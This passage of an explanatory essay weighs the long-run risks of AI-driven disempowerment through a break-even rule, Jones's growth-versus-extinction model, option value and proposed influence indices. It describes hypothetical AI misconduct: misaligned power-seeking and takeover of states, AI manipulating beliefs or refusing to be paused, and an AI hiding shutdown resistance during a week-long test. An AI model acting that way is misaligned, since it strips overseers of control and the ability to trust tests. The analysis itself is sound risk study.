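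### Whether permanent loss requires a power-seeking AI

Another critic argued that none of Clarke's mechanisms locks in a *bad* outcome unless AI systems seek power. The other mechanisms explain why a society might be unable to give up AI, but it could still improve the AI it had. For instance, banning social media would be very difficult, yet YouTube changed its recommendation system, which originally maximised clicks.

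Christiano largely agreed, saying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". Without it, he thought, the bias towards measurable goals might still stop people from using AI well on problems where feedback is slow, such as improving government, but he called that a missed opportunity and not in itself a threat to humanity's future. So the harm in Part I of his scenario may not require AI systems that seek power, though such systems are mostly what would make it permanent.

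A country that has forgotten how to train detectives could probably relearn in a generation or two. Even a century of confusion is only 0.01% of a million years, so on the total view it hardly matters unless something permanently prevents recovery. But a century of confusion would last the whole life of someone born at its start. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive should therefore worry about all five mechanisms, while someone who holds the total view should worry mainly about opposition.

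The critic's argument is weaker if people can't tell what needs fixing, or if those who can aren't in charge. A small group of people who controlled the AI systems, rather than the AI itself, could also block repairs for as long as they and their successors stayed in power.

A world in which people keep a little influence may not last either. Carl Shulman thought this middle ground was unstable, but hoped that fairly well-aligned AI would help people build something better. Someone questioned this hope because a slightly misaligned system might also pursue slightly wrong goals when asked to improve its successor. People could prevent this by checking the system's work, but if checking were that easy, misalignment would hardly have been a problem in the first place.

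Shulman allowed for one mixed outcome, in which a balance of power preserves both AI-controlled and human-controlled states. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control. If he is right that most other mixtures are unstable, an assessor should focus more on how likely people are to lose nearly all their influence than on how much they would keep.

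### A break-even rule

Suppose the AI path brings a near-term gain G. Compared with the slower path, it also adds a probability p that people will permanently lose a share s of the long-run value L. The expected loss is p × s × L, so the AI path is worthwhile only if

p < G / (s × L)

In a hypothetical case, G is worth ten years of wellbeing at today's level, and s is 0.99, as in Shah's picture. The limit on p then depends on how the assessor counts the future.

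| How the assessor counts the future | L, in years of today's wellbeing | L compared with G | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted at 2% a year | 50 | 5G | About 20% |
| No discounting, but a 0.1% chance of extinction each year | 1,000 | 100G | About 1% |
| No discounting, and humanity lasts a million years | 1,000,000 | 100,000G | About 1 in 100,000 |

Two people could therefore agree that the AI path adds a 5% chance of permanent loss, agree about every near-term benefit, and still reach opposite verdicts. For someone who counted only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, the limit would be about 25% if those people also stood to lose 99% of their wellbeing. In Shah's picture those people lose nothing, so there would be no limit.

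Nobody can estimate p to within one in 100,000, as the last row seems to require, but in practice an assessor with such a large L can ignore G and ask which path is safer. That might be the AI path. Suppose AI adds a 3% chance that people lose control for good, but better vaccines and diplomacy lower the chance that a pandemic or nuclear war destroys civilisation from 4% to 2%. If both disasters are about equally bad, p is 1%. If AI lowered the chance of the other disasters to 0.5%, p would be −0.5%, and someone who cared only about the very long run should prefer the AI path even if it made nobody richer.

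The slower path usually leads to advanced AI too, only later, so p is the difference in risk between the two paths. If adopting AI now carries a 10% chance of permanent loss and adopting it 18 years later carries an 8% chance, p is 2%. An optimist who says people will build AI anyway therefore has a good reason to use a smaller p, but still has to explain why the extra 18 years wouldn't reduce the risk.

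### How much danger growth could justify

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a version of this trade-off in which the possible loss is human extinction. He asks when society should continue with rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. Stanford's business school, where he works, describes a case in which AI brings extraordinary growth and a 1% chance each year of ending the world.

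In the simplest version of the model, society can stop using AI whenever it likes and keep the income it has reached. It should carry on until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly danger

If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the danger is 1%, the ratio of growth to danger is 10. Suppose a year of life is initially worth 6 times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The formula then gives these results.

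| γ | When to stop | Income by then (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | After 2.4 years | 1.3 | 2.4% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds as much to people's wellbeing as the last, so Jones finds that they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, their wellbeing has a ceiling. In the example with γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would be worth only a sixth more than today's, which could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. People would accept more danger if AI were also expected to lower death rates, since they would then be weighing years of life lost against years gained.

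In the break-even rule, γ mostly affects G, while views about future people affect L. Jones calculates what people would risk for their own consumption and survival. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* complained that the paper ignores the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. Someone who holds the total view would agree, because they would not accept a 33% chance of losing a million years for any income. But the objection would matter little to someone who holds a person-affecting view.

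Jones assumes that society can always stop using AI, and this assumption is a problem for everyone. If people became unable to stop after a few years, as Clarke fears, the 1% annual danger would continue, and humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. The option to stop is therefore very valuable in this model, and a society on the AI path might lose it without noticing.

Society can also spend money on making AI safer. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a later paper by Jones estimates that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. The 2025 article objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and examines what incentives it would have to help them instead. If those incentives were strong, s could be well below 0.99.

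### What waiting is worth

The break-even rule compares only two choices, but society can often postpone the decision. Suppose adopting AI now is worth 100 points if people can keep control of it and −500 if they can't, and the chance that they can't is 10%. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it.

Now suppose society could learn whether people can keep control by waiting five years, but would lose 10 points of the benefit. It would adopt AI only if they could, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 90 = 81, which is 41 points more than adopting now. Economists call this advantage *option value*, and Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the idea in 1974 to analyse decisions about developing wild land.

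Waiting is valuable here because the mistake is permanent. If society could undo it with a loss of only 20 points, adopting AI at once would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which beats waiting. People also have to learn something from the delay. In the original example, if the danger exists, the delay must have at least an 18% chance of revealing it to be worthwhile. If nobody studied the systems during the five years, society would lose nine points for no benefit. The same holds for the AI developer in Gan's model.

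People may also learn little about AI unless they use it, which is an argument for adopting it gradually. Ruan cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that gradual adoption may be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain and its users don't bear all of them. A country could start with tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as sorting its post, and leave the courts until later. Estimates of how long to wait are fragile, though. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds pauses to Jones's model, but its author later found an error in the code. The corrected version supports pausing for some parameter values.

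How much a country loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do, as well as on the deaths that faster medical research might have prevented. If another country presses ahead and its AI systems end up controlling both countries, the one that waited has given up the benefits of moving sooner to keep a choice it can no longer make. Waiting is most valuable when countries do it together, or when the danger is mostly local, as with a police service.

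Clarke adds that the speed of change affects how much people learn from early accidents. If AI progresses too fast, the first warning may come too late, but if it progresses too slowly, people may ignore the warnings, as they did with climate change. He is very uncertain which is worse, but suspects it is faster progress, because institutions react slowly even when alarmed. He recommends describing in advance what an early warning would look like, so that people recognise one when it comes.

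A society that has already adopted AI can also pay to keep the option of going back. Suppose L is 100G and the AI path adds a 2% chance of permanent loss. With s at 0.99, the expected loss is 1.98G, so the path is not worth taking. If training human doctors, judges and engineers lowered that chance to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to about 0.5G. Society could spend almost half of its near-term gain on the training and still benefit overall. But a government trying to improve efficiency might cut this spending first, because it would look wasteful in most years.

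### Trying to measure influence

To apply any of this, an assessor needs to know how much influence people have and whether they could get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people's influence at a given time with a number from 0 to 1, and represents the chance of avoiding permanent loss with a separate probability. A country might score 0.3 today but be able to recover at the next election, while another might score 0.8 but be losing its last chance to change course. The break-even rule needs the probability, not the score. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their 0-to-1 range is not a calibrated scale, and the score doesn't show how influence is shared. Humanity might score high under a dictator who kept full control of the AI systems, even if almost nobody else had any say.

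Sahoo (2026) makes a more detailed proposal for culture in *Memetic Capture*. He argues that people notice when they lose jobs or political power, but may not notice a change in culture because it also changes what they want. His Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted average of four parts, and citizens chosen by lot would set the weights. He hasn't calculated the index for any real place, so the scores below are for an invented country.

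| Part of the index | Invented figures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Production: 1 minus AI's share of people's attention | AI makes 50% of the music and 20% of the news people consume, weighted equally | 0.65 |
| Selection: share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | A feed with 9 million users and 10% oversight, and a newspaper with 1 million readers and full oversight | 0.19 |
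| Participation: time spent with people as a share of all social time, including time with AI | 3 hours with people and 1 hour with AI | 0.75 |
| Diversity: variety of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture, up to 1 | Four-fifths as varied | 0.80 |
| Overall, with equal weights | | 0.60 |

If any part of the score fell by more than a set number of percentage points in a year, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would have to show that their systems weren't to blame. This is better than relying on the overall score, which could stay the same if the newspaper closed while the music became more varied.

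Each part of the index can still mislead. Songs count as fully human production even if the songwriter writes whatever the feed promotes. The participation score is a ratio, so someone who sees a friend for ten minutes a week and never talks to an AI scores a perfect 1. Oversight counts as meaningful only if people overrule the software often enough, and editors could meet that threshold by overruling it on stories that don't matter. Sahoo concedes that the standard for diversity would have to change if human culture itself became narrower. He also accepts that a community might freely choose more AI-made culture and lower its own score, so a lower score could show that influence had moved without showing that this was bad.

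At the other extreme, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines an index for one person and one AI adviser. Somebody starts by asking for driving directions and checks them. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he can't reconstruct the route by himself. If ε is the share of his behaviour that follows the advice, then

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

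where η is how strongly each message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, ε goes from 0 to about 63% after 100 such messages. The index of disempowerment is what he could originally have achieved alone, judged by his original wants, minus what he can now expect to achieve. It combines two losses, the harm that past advice has already done and his reduced ability to guarantee a good result whatever the adviser says next. It then subtracts a credit if the adviser is actually helpful, so a good adviser can give him a negative score, meaning that he has gained.

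Oberman leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skills through disuse, and the index covers a single relationship, not a society. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to combine many people's power, which it defines as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. But it doesn't examine people's ability to influence what others can achieve, which is much of what voters, campaigners and trade unions do. Its measure is also meant as an objective for AI systems, and the paper warns that a system pursuing it might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to be paused, or move power from some people to others. An index of influence can therefore go wrong in the same way as crime figures once an AI system is rewarded for raising it.

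The best real data so far concern individual conversations. In feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because different users were giving feedback, because people had come to trust AI more, or for some other reason. They also don't treat every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants. That is reasonable for one person in ordinary circumstances, but a society also has to consider what happens if GPS fails or someone else controls where it guides people.

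None of these measures gives the probability that a loss of influence is permanent. An assessor could get some evidence by testing whether people can still manage without the AI. The invented city could run one district's police without it for a week each year and see whether officers can answer calls and solve cases. If they couldn't, the city would have found a dependency while there was still time to train more officers. Passing the test would be less informative, because an AI system that meant to resist being switched off for good might have no reason to resist a week-long shutdown.
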